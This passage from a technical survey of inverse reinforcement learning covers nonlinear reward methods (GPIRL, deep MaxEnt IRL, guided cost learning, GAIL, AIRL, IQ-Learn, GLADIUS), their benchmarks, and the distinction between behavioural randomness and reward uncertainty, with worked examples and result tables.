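$$K_{uu}^{-1}K_{ur}(d_E-d_r) - K_{uu}^{-1}u.$$

The difference in visits changes the rewards so that the policy acts more like the demonstrator, and the last term keeps the rewards smooth and close to zero. Similar gradients, calculated through the kernel, update $\beta$ and $\Lambda$.

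The objective has a degenerate solution, because the term $-\tfrac12\log|K_{uu}|$ can grow without limit if the kernel makes all inducing points vary together and their rewards shrink towards zero. Levine and colleagues prevented this with a prior that penalises kernels under which two inducing points become redundant. They also added a penalty that favours few relevant features.

Using a small number of inducing points also keeps the calculation manageable, because the time needed to invert $K_{uu}$ grows with the cube of that number. On a grid of 1,024 cells, using 100 inducing points instead of all the cells makes the inversion about 1,000 times faster. Levine and colleagues used the states on the demonstrated paths plus a random selection of others. Two well-placed points are enough for a reward with only two constant regions, but nobody knows in advance where to put them.

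### Neural networks and the chain rule

Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner (2015), in *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the weighted sum in MaxEnt IRL with a neural network $r_\theta(s)$. The rest of the method stays almost the same. The reward affects the likelihood only through its values in the states, so the chain rule splits the gradient into two parts:

$$\nabla_\theta\,\ell = \sum_s \big(d_E(s) - d_\theta(s)\big)\,\nabla_\theta\, r_\theta(s).$$

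The difference in visits comes from MaxEnt IRL, and the derivative of the reward comes from backpropagation, the standard way to calculate how each weight affects a network's output. If the reward is linear, $\nabla_\theta r_\theta(s)$ is the feature vector, and the formula becomes the familiar difference in feature expectations.

In each round of training, the network computes a reward for every state, and the usual backward and forward passes turn those rewards into expected visits to each state. Backpropagating the differences between the expected visits and the demonstrator's visits then updates the network's weights. A penalty on large weights limits overfitting.

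For the two-route driver, suppose the network has a hidden unit that computes $\max(0, \text{narrow} + \text{dark} - 1)$, which equals 1 on narrow dark streets and 0 on all others. With zero output weights, the model takes each route half the time. The driver uses each street on route A 0.38 more times per trip than the model does, and each street on route B 0.38 fewer times. These differences cancel in the gradients for the narrow-street and dark-street weights. The hidden unit is active only on the narrow dark street, so its output weight has a gradient of −0.38. Training lowers that weight to −2, which reproduces the driver's choices. In a full network, training also changes the hidden units' own weights, so the designer doesn't have to specify this combination of features.

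The time the trained network takes to score a new state doesn't depend on the number of demonstrations. With GPIRL, that time grows with the number of inducing points, and Wulfmeier and colleagues argued that complicated rewards would need too many for GPIRL to be practical.

A network can also learn features from raw maps. Convolutional layers apply the same small filter at every location, so they can detect patterns around a cell. Wulfmeier and colleagues gave a five-layer network only the objects in each cell, without precomputed distances. It needed more demonstrations, but with enough of them it approached the performance of the network with hand-designed features.

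### Objectworld and Binaryworld

Between 2011 and 2015, researchers compared these methods on small artificial grids with known rewards. Their main score was the expected value difference, which is how much true reward one loses by following the best policy for the learned reward. They measured it on the grid used for training and on new grids, to test whether the learned reward transferred.

Levine and colleagues' Objectworld is a 32-by-32 grid with coloured objects in random places. A cell's reward is positive if it is within 3 cells of an object of colour 1 and within 2 cells of one of colour 2, negative if only colour 1 is close enough, and zero otherwise. Being near colour 2 therefore matters only near colour 1, which a weighted sum of distances cannot express. The other colours are distractions, and each move has a 30 per cent chance of going in a random direction.

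Levine and colleagues found that with 16 or more eight-step demonstrations, GPIRL learned rewards that performed as well as the true reward, even on new grids. Linear MaxEnt IRL and FIRL improved with more data but still performed worse. FIRL had learned an overly complicated reward that made the demonstrator's mistakes optimal.

Wulfmeier and colleagues repeated the test with demonstrations in which 30 per cent of the actions were random. Their network, which had two hidden layers, needed more demonstrations than GPIRL to reach similar performance and overfitted slightly more when there were many distracting colours.

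Their own benchmark, Binaryworld, gave the opposite result. Each cell is red or blue, and its features are the colours of the nine cells in the 3-by-3 block around it. The reward is positive if exactly four of the nine are blue, negative if exactly five are, and zero otherwise. If the rewards are +1, −1 and 0, the best weighted sum of the nine colours explains only about 5 per cent of the variation in reward.

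The kernel makes this problem hard for GPIRL. Changing one red cell to blue can turn a reward of +1 into −1, but the kernel makes similar rewards more probable for two such similar blocks. With $\beta$ and all the feature weights at 1, two rewards of +1 are nearly seven times as probable as one of +1 and one of −1. Larger feature weights weaken this effect, but then GPIRL learns little about one colour pattern from another, and there are 512 patterns.

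A network can count the blue cells instead. If $b$ is their number, four hidden units are enough to express the reward exactly:

$$r = [b-3]_+ - 3[b-4]_+ + 3[b-5]_+ - [b-6]_+,$$

where $[x]_+$ is $x$ if positive and 0 otherwise. In Wulfmeier and colleagues' test, the network recovered the reward accurately from 128 demonstrations. GPIRL was often right about patterns it had seen but wrong about new ones. A Bayesian relative of FIRL also did poorly, because logical conjunctions have to describe the patterns one at a time.

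Some Gaussian processes avoid this weakness. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Deep Gaussian Process*, Jin, Damianou and colleagues (2015) placed another Gaussian process before the one that computes the reward. The added layer rearranges the feature vectors so that those with the same reward lie close together. On Binaryworld, ordinary GPIRL performed reasonably well on the training grid, but the deep version did much better on new grids. They did not compare their method with Wulfmeier and colleagues' network.

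The benchmarks were designed so that linear rewards would fail, as Levine and colleagues said of their own experiments. They expected linear MaxEnt IRL to perform about as well as GPIRL when the right features are already available.

### Continuous movements

Solving for a policy over a grid becomes impossible when the state includes many continuous quantities, such as the angles and speeds of a robot's joints. Ten quantities with 100 values each give $10^{20}$ states. When the dynamics are known and deterministic, *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples* (Levine and Koltun, 2012) avoids this problem by considering only paths close to the demonstrations.

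Let $R(\mathbf u)$ be the total reward of a path as a function of its actions $\mathbf u$, and let $g$ and $H$ be its first and second derivatives at the demonstrated actions. Replacing $R$ with the quadratic function that has these derivatives turns the partition function into a Gaussian integral, which gives

$$\log P(\mathbf u) \approx \tfrac12\, g^\top H^{-1} g + \tfrac12\log|-H| - \tfrac{d}{2}\log 2\pi,$$

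where $d$ is the number of action values along the path. The likelihood is high when the demonstration lies near a sharp peak of the reward. Evaluating it takes only derivatives along the recorded path, so there is no policy to compute in an inner loop. The reward can be linear or a Gaussian process.

The demonstration then only needs to be better than similar paths. Levine and Koltun give the example of a driver who takes every turn perfectly but follows a poor route. Earlier methods would look for a reward that explains the route, while this one learns from the turns. But it can't learn a preference for motorways from drivers who choose them over town routes, because the two routes are too far apart.

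### What is lost with a nonlinear reward

For deterministic moves, the MaxEnt log-likelihood is still concave in the reward values themselves. It may no longer be concave in the parameters that produce them. Writing $R_\theta(\tau)$ for the total reward of a path and differentiating twice gives

$$\nabla^2\ell = -\operatorname{Cov}_\theta[\nabla R_\theta(\tau)] + \sum_s\big(d_E(s)-d_\theta(s)\big)\nabla^2 r_\theta(s).$$

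The covariance term also appears in the linear case. The other term is zero for a linear reward but can have either sign for a nonlinear one, so the log-likelihood can curve upwards.

Training a nonlinear reward can get stuck, as the three-route commute, where the driver averages 27 minutes, shows. Suppose the reward is $-\max(0, \theta \times \text{minutes})$, the simplest network with one hidden unit. The best value of $\theta$ is 0.417, which reproduces the linear solution. But if training starts at a negative $\theta$, the unit outputs zero for every route, and the model gives each route a probability of one third. Small changes in $\theta$ don't change these probabilities, so the gradient is zero and training stops at an average log-likelihood of −1.10, compared with −0.90 at the best value.

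Levine and colleagues restarted GPIRL from several random values, which helps but doesn't guarantee that any run finds the best fit. For a linear reward, every best-fitting set of weights gives the same path distribution, but two networks trained on the same recordings can stop at different rewards and make different predictions. Some differences in the parameters are harmless, since swapping two hidden units along with their weights leaves the reward unchanged.

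A nonlinear reward also changes the guarantee that a policy matching the demonstrator's features performs as well as the demonstrator. If the reward network's last layer is a weighted sum of hidden units, a zero gradient means that the policy matches the demonstrator's average output for each unit (only approximately if there is a penalty on large weights). The policy then earns as much as the demonstrator under the fitted reward and any other weighted sum of the same units. The guarantee covers the true reward only if it is also such a sum.

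If the learner visited every state as often as the demonstrator does, the guarantee would hold again for any reward that depends on the state. But when there are many states, a few recorded paths give poor estimates of these frequencies. Ratliff and colleagues therefore regard feature matching as the wrong goal for nonlinear rewards, and define success by how closely the planned behaviour resembles the demonstration.

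### From test grids to real roads

Wulfmeier's *Efficient Supervision for Robot Learning* summarises later work that trained deep MaxEnt rewards on 120 kilometres of driving by 13 people. The recordings gave 25,000 sample paths, and the networks computed a cost map from laser scans of the surroundings. These maps identified drivable paths and predicted human driving better than hand-designed cost functions. The method used only the scan from the start of each path, which limited its use around moving traffic.

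*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* describes a much larger study, on a road network of 200 million states. Training the worldwide model took the equivalent of 1.4 years on one graphics processor. Its routes exactly matched those of 49.6 per cent of drivers, compared with 42.8 per cent for routes based on travel time with hand-tuned penalties, a relative gain of 16 per cent. For mopeds and other two-wheelers, the relative gain was 24 per cent in nine test areas.

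Nearly all of the reward's 360 million parameters belong to its linear part. They are separate adjustments for individual links, where a link is a permitted move from one road segment to the next. This part is linear because each adjustment is the weight on a feature that equals 1 on that link and 0 everywhere else. The neural part has only 144,000 parameters. The table shows the share of trips in the nine test areas for which each reward predicted the exact route, using the researchers' Receding Horizon Inverse Planning.

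| Reward | Parameters worldwide | Cars | Two-wheelers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel time with hand-tuned penalties | – | 42.7% | 44.8% |
| Linear | 3,900 | 45.5% | 49.4% |
| Neural network | 144,000 | 46.3% | 50.0% |
| One adjustment per link | 360 million | 49.3% | 54.1% |
| Neural network plus one adjustment per link | 360 million | 50.3% | 55.6% |

For cars, replacing the linear reward with a neural network added 0.7 percentage points, while replacing it with the link adjustments, which capture detailed local information, added 3.7. Combining the network with the link adjustments added another percentage point.

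Some of that information corrects the map instead of revealing a preference. In Nottingham, the map marked a usable road as private because it had a gate, but the gate was never closed, and the model learned a large positive adjustment for that road. In Spokane, the map showed a road as open to cars although posts blocked it, and the model learned a large negative adjustment. Such adjustments improve directions but can't transfer to other roads. The researchers also trained a separate reward for each region, and each performed worse outside its own region.

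A reward can also predict the best route well while giving poor probabilities. The average log probability of a driver's actual route was −3.9 with the linear reward and −26.7 with only the link adjustments, even though the link adjustments predicted more routes exactly. Combining the adjustments with the neural network raised the average to −2.9.

To speed up training, the researchers simplified the road network by merging each segment that has only one exit with the segment that follows and adding up their features. This leaves the total reward unchanged if the reward is linear. For a neural network it is an approximation, because the reward for the combined features may not equal the sum of the separate rewards. Merging and a related compression step made training 2.7 times faster with almost no effect on accuracy.

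Researchers still use simpler rewards alongside flexible ones. Two of the 2026 papers, Alkır and colleagues' study of large populations and Audiffren and colleagues' work on paths of unknown quality, fit a single maximum-entropy reward.

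## What if the environment can only be sampled?

The backward pass of MaxEnt IRL needs transition probabilities, which nobody can write down for a robot that pours almonds from one cup into another. One can only let the robot try something and record what happens. The pass also needs a list of states, and joint angles and speeds take too many values to list. Since 2016, researchers have developed methods that estimate a reward from recorded attempts instead.

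### Estimating the partition function from samples

Let $R_\theta(\tau)$ be the total reward that a neural network gives to path $\tau$. The log-likelihood of the demonstrations is their average reward minus $\log Z(\theta)$, and $Z(\theta)$ is a sum over every possible path. Suppose we can draw $M$ paths from some other distribution $q$, the sampler, whose probabilities we know. Multiplying and dividing by $q$ gives

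$$Z(\theta) = \sum_\tau q(\tau)\,\frac{e^{R_\theta(\tau)}}{q(\tau)} \approx \frac1M\sum_{j=1}^M w_j, \qquad w_j = \frac{e^{R_\theta(\tau_j)}}{q(\tau_j)}.$$

This is importance sampling, and the $w_j$ are importance weights. A path that the sampler rarely picks gets a larger weight to make up for its rarity. Differentiating the log-likelihood of $N$ demonstrations then gives

$$\nabla\ell \approx \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\nabla R_\theta(\tau_i) \;-\; \sum_{j=1}^M\frac{w_j}{\sum_k w_k}\,\nabla R_\theta(\tau_j).$$

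The first sum is over the demonstrations and the second is over the samples. As in MaxEnt IRL, the gradient is the demonstrator's behavior minus the behavior expected under the model, but weighted samples replace the forward pass. *Guided Cost Learning* (Finn, Levine and Abbeel, 2016) derived this version for nonlinear rewards.

The three-route commute shows why the choice of sampler matters. At the fitted weight of −0.417 per minute, the model takes the town route on only 12 per cent of trips. Suppose the sampler picks it 80 per cent of the time and each of the others 10 per cent. If ten samples contain one motorway trip, one ring-road trip and eight town trips, the importance weights reproduce the model's probabilities and the gradient is correctly zero. But there is a 35 per cent chance that ten samples contain no motorway trip. If they contain one ring-road trip and nine town trips, the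 model's estimated average journey time is 28.7 minutes instead of 27, and a gradient step would change a weight that was already right.

### A partly trained policy as the sampler

The ideal sampler picks each path with probability proportional to $e^{R_\theta(\tau)}$. All the importance weights are then equal, and even one sample gives $Z$ exactly. But that is the distribution we are trying to compute, and reaching it takes a full round of reinforcement learning for every new reward. Guided cost learning goes only part of the way each time:

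1. Run the current policy a few times and add the resulting paths to the collection.
2. Update the reward network, using the gradient above and all the paths collected so far.
3. Improve the policy slightly for the new reward, with a limit on how far it may change, and return to step 1.

The policy step maximises reward plus entropy, so with enough steps the policy would become the ideal sampler. Until then, it is not fully optimised for the current reward. Stopping this optimisation early would normally distort the learned reward, but here the importance weights correct for the unfinished policy while adding some noise. Some earlier researchers had suggested dropping the weights, but Finn and colleagues showed that without them the likelihood estimate is wrong even with unlimited samples, and the method fails to recover good rewards.

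They also had to include demonstrations among the samples when batches were small. Otherwise the network often raised the reward of a demonstrated path without limit, because no sample resembled that path and the estimate of $Z$ didn't rise with it.

To calculate $q$, Finn and colleagues fitted simple linear models of the robot's motion around its current path. Later methods need only the policy's action probabilities, because the model and the sampler both multiply a path's probability by the same transition probabilities, which cancel in the ratio. When outcomes are random, however, this amounts to using the 2008 approximation, which overvalues gambles.

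Finn and colleagues tested the method on a real robot that had to place a plate in a dish rack and pour almonds into a cup. A person demonstrated each task 25 to 30 times by guiding the arm. The researchers' hand-written reward for the plate task had made the robot move so forcefully that it cracked a plate. The table gives success rates for new positions of the rack slot or cup. The earlier method, relative entropy IRL, draws its samples from a fixed distribution.

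| Task and type of reward | Relative entropy IRL | Guided cost learning, run again for the new position | New policy trained on the reward already learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plate, neural network | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Almonds, neural network | 10% | 84.7% | 34% |
| Almonds, linear | 0% | 0% | – |

The method returns one reward network and one policy. On the almond task, the policy was much more useful than the reward, which worked only a third of the time when the researchers reused it for a new cup position. Finn and colleagues say that on complex tasks the learned rewards tend to explain the demonstrations only locally. The samples come from around the current policy, so they do little to constrain the reward elsewhere. They note that one can keep the policy and discard the reward, but this doesn't help someone who wanted the reward.

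### The link to generative adversarial networks

In a generative adversarial network (GAN), a generator produces artificial examples, such as images, and a discriminator estimates the probability that a given example is real. Training alternates between improving the discriminator and changing the generator so that the discriminator makes more mistakes. If an example has probability $p$ in the real data and the generator produces it with probability $\pi$, the best possible discriminator outputs $p/(p+\pi)$ for that example.

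In a second paper from 2016, Finn, Christiano and others turned this into a method for IRL. The demonstrations are the real examples and the policy is the generator. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the discriminator as

$$D(\tau) = \frac{e^{f(\tau)}}{e^{f(\tau)} + \pi(\tau)},$$

where $f$ is a neural network and $\pi(\tau)$ is the policy's known probability of the path. Comparing this with the best possible discriminator shows that training drives $f$ towards $\log p$. In MaxEnt IRL with deterministic moves, $\log p(\tau)$ is the path's reward minus $\log Z$. The trained classifier therefore gives the reward up to a constant, and there is no need to estimate $Z$ separately. For the three-route commute, $f$ would be −0.48 for the motorway, −1.32 for the ring road and −2.15 for the town route. It falls by 0.83 for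 every two extra minutes, or 0.417 per minute.

The policy's training signal is $\log D - \log(1-D)$, which simplifies to $f - \log\pi$. Its average is reward plus entropy, which is also the sampler's objective in guided cost learning. When the policy matches the demonstrator, $D$ is one half for every path, but $f$ still contains the reward because $f$ and $\pi$ are separate terms in the formula for $D$.

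### Imitation without a reward

Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, asked why anyone who only wants a machine to imitate should learn a reward first. They work with a policy's occupancy measure $\rho_\pi(s,a)$, the expected discounted number of times it takes each action in each state. They proved that fitting a reward by maximum causal entropy IRL and then training a policy on it gives the same policy as solving

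$$\min_\pi\; \psi^*(\rho_\pi - \rho_E) - H(\pi).$$

Here $\rho_E$ is the demonstrator's occupancy measure, $H$ is the causal entropy, and $\psi^*$ measures the mismatch in a way that depends on how the IRL step penalises rewards. If that step has no penalty, the policy matches the demonstrator's occupancy measure exactly, and the rewards are the Lagrange multipliers that enforce the match.

Matching the recordings exactly is a bad target when there are few of them. Most actions in a large environment never appear in the recordings, and an exact match would require the policy to avoid them all. Ho and Ermon therefore chose a penalty that makes the mismatch a Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ and which a GAN discriminator can estimate. Their algorithm, GAIL, trains a discriminator to distinguish the learner's actions from the demonstrator's, then updates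 the policy to make them harder to distinguish.

GAIL's discriminator is an ordinary classifier, with no separate term for the policy's probabilities. The optimal discriminator estimates $\rho_\pi/(\rho_\pi+\rho_E)$, the probability that an action came from the learner, which changes whenever the learner does. Once the learner matches the expert perfectly, as Fu and colleagues point out, the discriminator outputs one half everywhere. Using it as a reward would then give every action the same score, and a constant reward fits any behaviour. Adding entropy to the objective would keep the match slightly imperfect, but Ho and Ermon set its weight to zero in all but one of their tasks. GAIL therefore returns a policy network but no reward that could be used to train a new policy elsewhere.

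GAIL imitated experts well. Ho and Ermon tested it on nine simulated control tasks, and on the harder ones it almost always reached at least 70 per cent of the expert's performance. On the simulated humanoid, GAIL matched the expert with every number of demonstrations they tried, while behavioural cloning never got above 60 per cent. GAIL's main drawback was that it needed about as much practice in the simulator as ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward.

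### Separating the reward from shaping

When Fu and colleagues implemented the path-based GAN method, it learned badly on all but the simplest task. Scores for whole paths are noisy, and the discriminator easily overfitted. They replaced paths with single actions, so that the discriminator compares $e^{f(s,a)}$ with $\pi(a\mid s)$. This fixed the imitation but not the reward. The best $f$ is now $\log\pi_E(a\mid s)$, the log of the demonstrator's policy, which is the same reward that kept the traveller pushing at the blocked bridge.

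Their solution, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), splits $f$ into a reward and a shaping term:

$$D(s,a,s') = \frac{e^{f(s,a,s')}}{e^{f(s,a,s')} + \pi(a\mid s)}, \qquad f(s,a,s') = g(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s).$$

One network represents the reward $g$, and a second represents the potential $h$. After training, one keeps $g$ and discards $h$. Fu and colleagues proved that $g$ equals the true reward and $h$ the demonstrator's value function, each up to a constant, under these conditions:

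- The true reward depends only on the current state, and so does $g$.
- Every action has a single certain outcome.
- A chain of states connects any two states, and each neighbouring pair in the chain can follow directly from some common state.
- The demonstrator follows the softmax policy, and training reaches the best possible discriminator.

The proof is short. The best $f$ is $\log\pi_E = Q - V$, which for certain outcomes is $r(s) + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$. Setting this equal to the split form and rearranging gives

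$$g(s) - r(s) + V(s) - h(s) = \gamma\big(V(s') - h(s')\big).$$

The left side doesn't depend on $s'$, so $V - h$ must have the same value at every state that can follow $s$. The chains extend this equality to all states, so $V - h$ is constant, and therefore $g - r$ is constant too.

The third condition fails, for example, if every action leads from a day state to a night state or the reverse, because no state can then lead to both kinds. With $\gamma = 0.9$, lowering the reward by 1 in every day state and raising it by 0.9 in every night state doesn't change behaviour, so AIRL could return either the original reward or the altered one. The theorem doesn't apply when outcomes are random, because $f$ varies with the outcome and $Q - V$ doesn't.

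### The disabled ant

Fu and colleagues tested transfer with a simulated four-legged robot called the ant. They learned a reward from demonstrations of the ant running forwards, then shrank and disabled its two front legs and trained a new policy on the learned reward. The scores below are averages over five runs.

| What they carried over | Score with the disabled ant |
|---|---|
| The true reward | 315.5 |
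| AIRL's reward, depending only on the state | 130.3 |
| Path-based GAN reward, depending only on the state | −43.4 |
| Path-based GAN reward, depending on state and action | −44.8 |
| GAIL's policy | −58.8 |

With AIRL's state-only reward, the ant turned to face forwards and crawled on its hind legs. It scored only 41 per cent of what it did with the true reward, but none of the alternatives got the ant to move forwards at all. AIRL also needed the restriction to states. In a small random environment, it recovered the true reward when $g$ depended only on the state. When $g$ could also depend on the action, a policy trained on it under new dynamics did little better than random choice.

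The cause, as at the blocked bridge, is that an action-dependent reward can credit the attempt instead of the result. Fu and colleagues proved that if the true reward depends only on the state, any reward that gives the right policy under all dynamics must also depend only on the state.

But many real costs, such as tolls, fuel and effort, depend on the action, so a state-only reward can't express them. The restriction can hurt performance even when training and testing use the same environment. On a simulated running robot called Half-Cheetah, AIRL scored 892 with a state-only reward and 1,840 with an action-dependent one, compared with 1,811 for the expert.

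*Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) lets the reward depend on the action and ties the potential $h$ to empowerment, a measure of how much an agent's actions influence what happens next. This narrows the choice among shaped rewards. But the algebra above implies that, when outcomes are certain, the reward is correct only if $h$ equals the demonstrator's value function up to a constant. Empowerment may not match that function, because a demonstrator who wants to reach one particular place may care little about influence.

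AIRL returns a single reward network alongside the potential and the policy. Even within one training run, that network can lose information about behaviour the policy has abandoned. To limit this, Fu and colleagues trained the discriminator on samples from the previous 20 rounds as well as the current one.

### One network for both the policy and the reward

Adversarial training is often unstable and sensitive to small implementation details. Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, avoid it by training only a Q-network. The softmax policy follows directly from $Q$, and so does the reward, by rearranging the soft Bellman equation:

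$$r(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')], \qquad V(s) = \log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}.$$

IQ-Learn looks for the $Q$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_E\big[\varphi\big(Q(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')]\big)\big] - (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}[V(s_0)],$$

where $\mathbb{E}_E$ averages over the demonstrator's actions, giving less weight to later ones. The function $\varphi$ includes a penalty on the reward; one choice is $\varphi(x) = x - \alpha x^2$, which discourages large rewards. The objective is concave in the Q-values, though not in the weights of a network that computes them. There is no inner loop, and Garg and colleagues needed fewer than 15 lines of code to add the method to an existing reinforcement learning algorithm. It can also learn from recordings alone, without new trials.

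If we remove the penalty, so that $\varphi(x) = x$, the values of successive states cancel along the demonstrator's paths, and the objective reduces to the average of $Q - V = \log\pi$. This is the objective of behavioural cloning, and adding any function of the state to $Q$ leaves it unchanged. Since the data determine only the policy, the penalty determines which of the shaped rewards that fit this policy is recovered. The quadratic penalty favours small rewards, whether or not the true ones are small.

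Garg and colleagues report a high correlation between the learned and true rewards on standard benchmarks, which is good evidence that the learned rewards contain useful information. But correlation does not depend on scale or a constant offset, so it can be high even when the learned reward values are wrong. IQ-Learn returns a single Q-network, from which one can calculate one policy and one reward.

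Maximum-likelihood IRL (ML-IRL; Zeng and colleagues, 2023) keeps a separate reward network. It first estimates the dynamics from the recordings, then looks for the reward that makes the recorded actions most probable. The procedure provably converges, but the proof guarantees the best fit only for linear rewards, as Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain (2025) explain in *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL*. The number of recordings needed to estimate the dynamics can also grow exponentially with the number of state variables. The output is again one reward function, fitted as if the estimated dynamics were correct.

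### Fixing the Q-values with a known reward

Kang and colleagues wanted to recover the exact reward from recordings without estimating the dynamics. Their method, GLADIUS, trains a Q-network to meet two conditions at once. The softmax policy must make the recorded actions probable, and $Q$ must satisfy the soft Bellman equation for an anchor action, whose reward the analyst already knows in every state. The first condition determines the differences between the actions' Q-values in each state, and the second determines the additive constant that those differences leave unknown.

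The second condition is hard to check from recordings because each one shows only one outcome. Suppose the anchor action has reward 0 and leads to a state worth 0 or 10, with equal probability. Ignoring discounting, its correct Q-value is 5. But every recorded outcome differs from 5 by 5, so the average squared error is 25 even though $Q$ is right. Training on that error would push the values of the two outcomes together. GLADIUS therefore adds a second network, $\zeta(s,a)$, that predicts the average value of the next state, and subtracts the part of the error that comes from chance:

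$$\min_Q\max_\zeta\;\text{average of}\;\Big[-\log\pi_Q(a\mid s) + \mathbf 1_{\text{anchor}}\Big\{\big(r + \gamma V(s') - Q(s,a)\big)^2 - \gamma^2\big(V(s') - \zeta(s,a)\big)^2\Big\}\Big].$$

The factor $\mathbf 1_{\text{anchor}}$ is 1 when the recorded action is the anchor and 0 otherwise. Training alternates between improving $\zeta$ and improving $Q$. The reward is then $Q(s,a) - \gamma\zeta(s,a)$, one number for each state and action.

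Kang and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, training reaches the best fit even though the objective isn't convex. The proof requires that changing the network's weights can move its outputs at the recorded states in any direction. A hidden unit stuck at zero, like the one in the three-route commute, violates this requirement. Sufficiently wide networks meet it with high probability, but the networks in the main experiments had two layers of only ten units each.

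The method is simpler when each action has only one possible outcome, because $\zeta$ is then unnecessary. Kang and colleagues cite work on language models as an example. The state is the text so far, and the choice of the next token (a word or part of a word) determines the next state. GLADIUS would still need a token with a known reward after every possible text, and there is no obvious candidate.

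They also criticise IQ-Learn and other methods that match occupancy measures. A perfect match makes the errors in the Bellman equation zero only on average over the demonstrator's visits. An error of +1 in one state can cancel an error of −1 in another, and states that the demonstrator never visits don't enter the average. A reward calculated from the resulting Q-values is therefore unreliable.

The main test was the bus problem that Rust introduced in 1987. Each period, a manager either keeps a bus running, at a cost that rises with its mileage, or pays 5 to replace the engine. The simulations recorded 100 decisions per bus. The table gives the average percentage error in the estimated reward. An estimate of zero everywhere would have an error of 100%.

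| Method | What it knows in advance | 50 buses | 1,000 buses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rust's nested fixed point | Dynamics, linear form of the reward | 3.6 | 0.7 |
| ML-IRL | Dynamics, linear form of the reward | 3.6 | 0.6 |
| GLADIUS | Reward of the anchor action | 3.4 | 0.5 |
| Behavioural cloning | Neither | 80.6 | 72.2 |
| IQ-Learn | Neither | 114.1 | 113.0 |

The comparison makes GLADIUS look somewhat better than it is. Its estimate of the replacement cost is almost exactly 5 at every mileage, which suggests that replacement was the anchor. In the detailed results for 50 buses, 44 per cent of the decisions are replacements. On the other decisions, GLADIUS's average error works out at 6 per cent, compared with 4 for ML-IRL. With 1,000 buses, GLADIUS had the lower error on those decisions too, at 0.5 per cent compared with 1.3. It also handled problems that are too large for methods that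 need transition probabilities. When Kang and colleagues added 100 irrelevant variables to the state, its error rose to only 11 per cent.

For imitation alone, behavioural cloning usually matched or slightly outperformed GLADIUS and IQ-Learn on three standard control tasks, though GLADIUS did better on Lunar Lander with one or three demonstrations.

Kang's *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) restricts GLADIUS's output to states and actions that the data cover, although the network also produces numbers for others. The next table shows the estimated reward for keeping a bus running and how often that decision appears among the 1,000 in the detailed 50-bus results.

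| Mileage | Times recorded | True reward | ML-IRL, 50 buses | GLADIUS, 50 buses | GLADIUS, 1,000 buses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 412 | −1 | −0.96 | −1.07 | −1.00 |
| 5 | 8 | −5 | −4.80 | −4.88 | −4.97 |
| 7 | 1 | −7 | −6.71 | −8.41 | −6.77 |
| 10 | 0 | −10 | −9.59 | −13.68 | −9.36 |

ML-IRL's estimates stay close to the true reward at high mileages because it was given the linear form of the reward. GLADIUS had to extrapolate, and its estimate of the cost at mileage 10 was 37 per cent too high with 50 buses and 6 per cent too low with 1,000. These errors barely affect the average error because decisions at such high mileages are so rare. GLADIUS gives both −13.68 and −1.07 as single numbers, with no indication that the first estimate is based on no decisions and the second on hundreds.

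## Why does a fitted nonlinear reward not show its own uncertainty?

A reward network takes a state and an action and returns one number. That number doesn't show whether it is based on hundreds of recorded decisions or on none, as some of GLADIUS's estimates in the bus problem are. Most methods since MaxEnt IRL also produce probabilities, which are easy to mistake for a measure of confidence in the reward.

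### Two kinds of spread

Suppose a traveller chooses each day between two routes that differ only in how many parks they pass. Let $x$ be the number of parks. The traveller picks the route with one park over the route with none on 8 of 10 trips. In the softmax model, the log-odds of a choice equal the difference in reward, so the best estimate of what the park adds is

$$r(1) - r(0) = \log\frac{0.8}{0.2} = \log 4 = 1.39.$$

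Now suppose the recordings cover 1,000 trips, with 800 past the park. The estimate is still 1.39, and the fitted policy still splits 80/20. That split is behavioural randomness, the day-to-day variation in choices that the model predicts for one fixed reward. Reward uncertainty is what we don't know about the reward, and it is much larger after 10 trips than after 1,000. A method that returns only a reward and a policy gives the same output in both cases.

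Someone's choices can be highly random even when we have little uncertainty about their reward, and the reverse can also happen. If someone divides a million trips evenly between the two routes, their behaviour is as random as possible, but we know that the value they place on the park is very close to zero. If someone passes the park on all three of their trips, their behaviour shows no randomness, but an indifferent traveller would do the same one time in eight, so we are still unsure how much they value the park.

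As Levine and Koltun explain, a MaxEnt demonstrator acts more predictably when the stakes are high and more randomly when the options have similar values. This randomness does not depend on the amount of data. Their method for continuous movements uses a Gaussian distribution over the actions near a recorded path. Its width depends on how quickly the reward falls when the actions change, so it too measures randomness in behaviour rather than uncertainty about the reward.

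### Does MaxEnt IRL return a distribution over rewards?

MaxEnt IRL estimates a single reward function, so it does not supply the missing uncertainty. Some reference works describe it differently. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* says that MaxEnt IRL "aims to find a distribution over reward functions", and Arora and Doshi write that researchers use the maximum entropy principle to obtain "a distribution over potential reward functions".

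In the 2008 paper, Ziebart and colleagues choose one value of $\theta$ by maximum likelihood. Their distribution is over paths for that value, and they describe the result as "a single stochastic policy". They do not assign probabilities to values of $\theta$.

Both reference works give the correct mathematics soon afterwards. Arora and Doshi say that the method recovers a distribution over trajectories. The equations in *Principles of Robot Autonomy* maximise the entropy of a trajectory distribution and end with one fitted weight vector. The textbook's wording resembles a sentence in *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*, which it recommends for further reading. But that sentence refers to "a distribution over behaviors", and the same work describes the maximum entropy principle as a way to obtain "the unique reward function".

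Near the end of the 2008 paper, Ziebart and colleagues speak loosely of learning a probability distribution over "driver preferences, destinations, and routes". Their model gives probabilities for routes and, through Bayes' theorem, for destinations. For preferences it gives only one set of weights, and the calculation for destinations treats those weights as exactly known.

The penalty on large weights, which allows for errors from a limited number of recordings, does not make the fit show its uncertainty. The penalised fit is a maximum a posteriori estimate, the single most probable $\theta$ under a posterior, so it gives the location of the posterior's peak but not its width.

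### Standard errors for a linear reward

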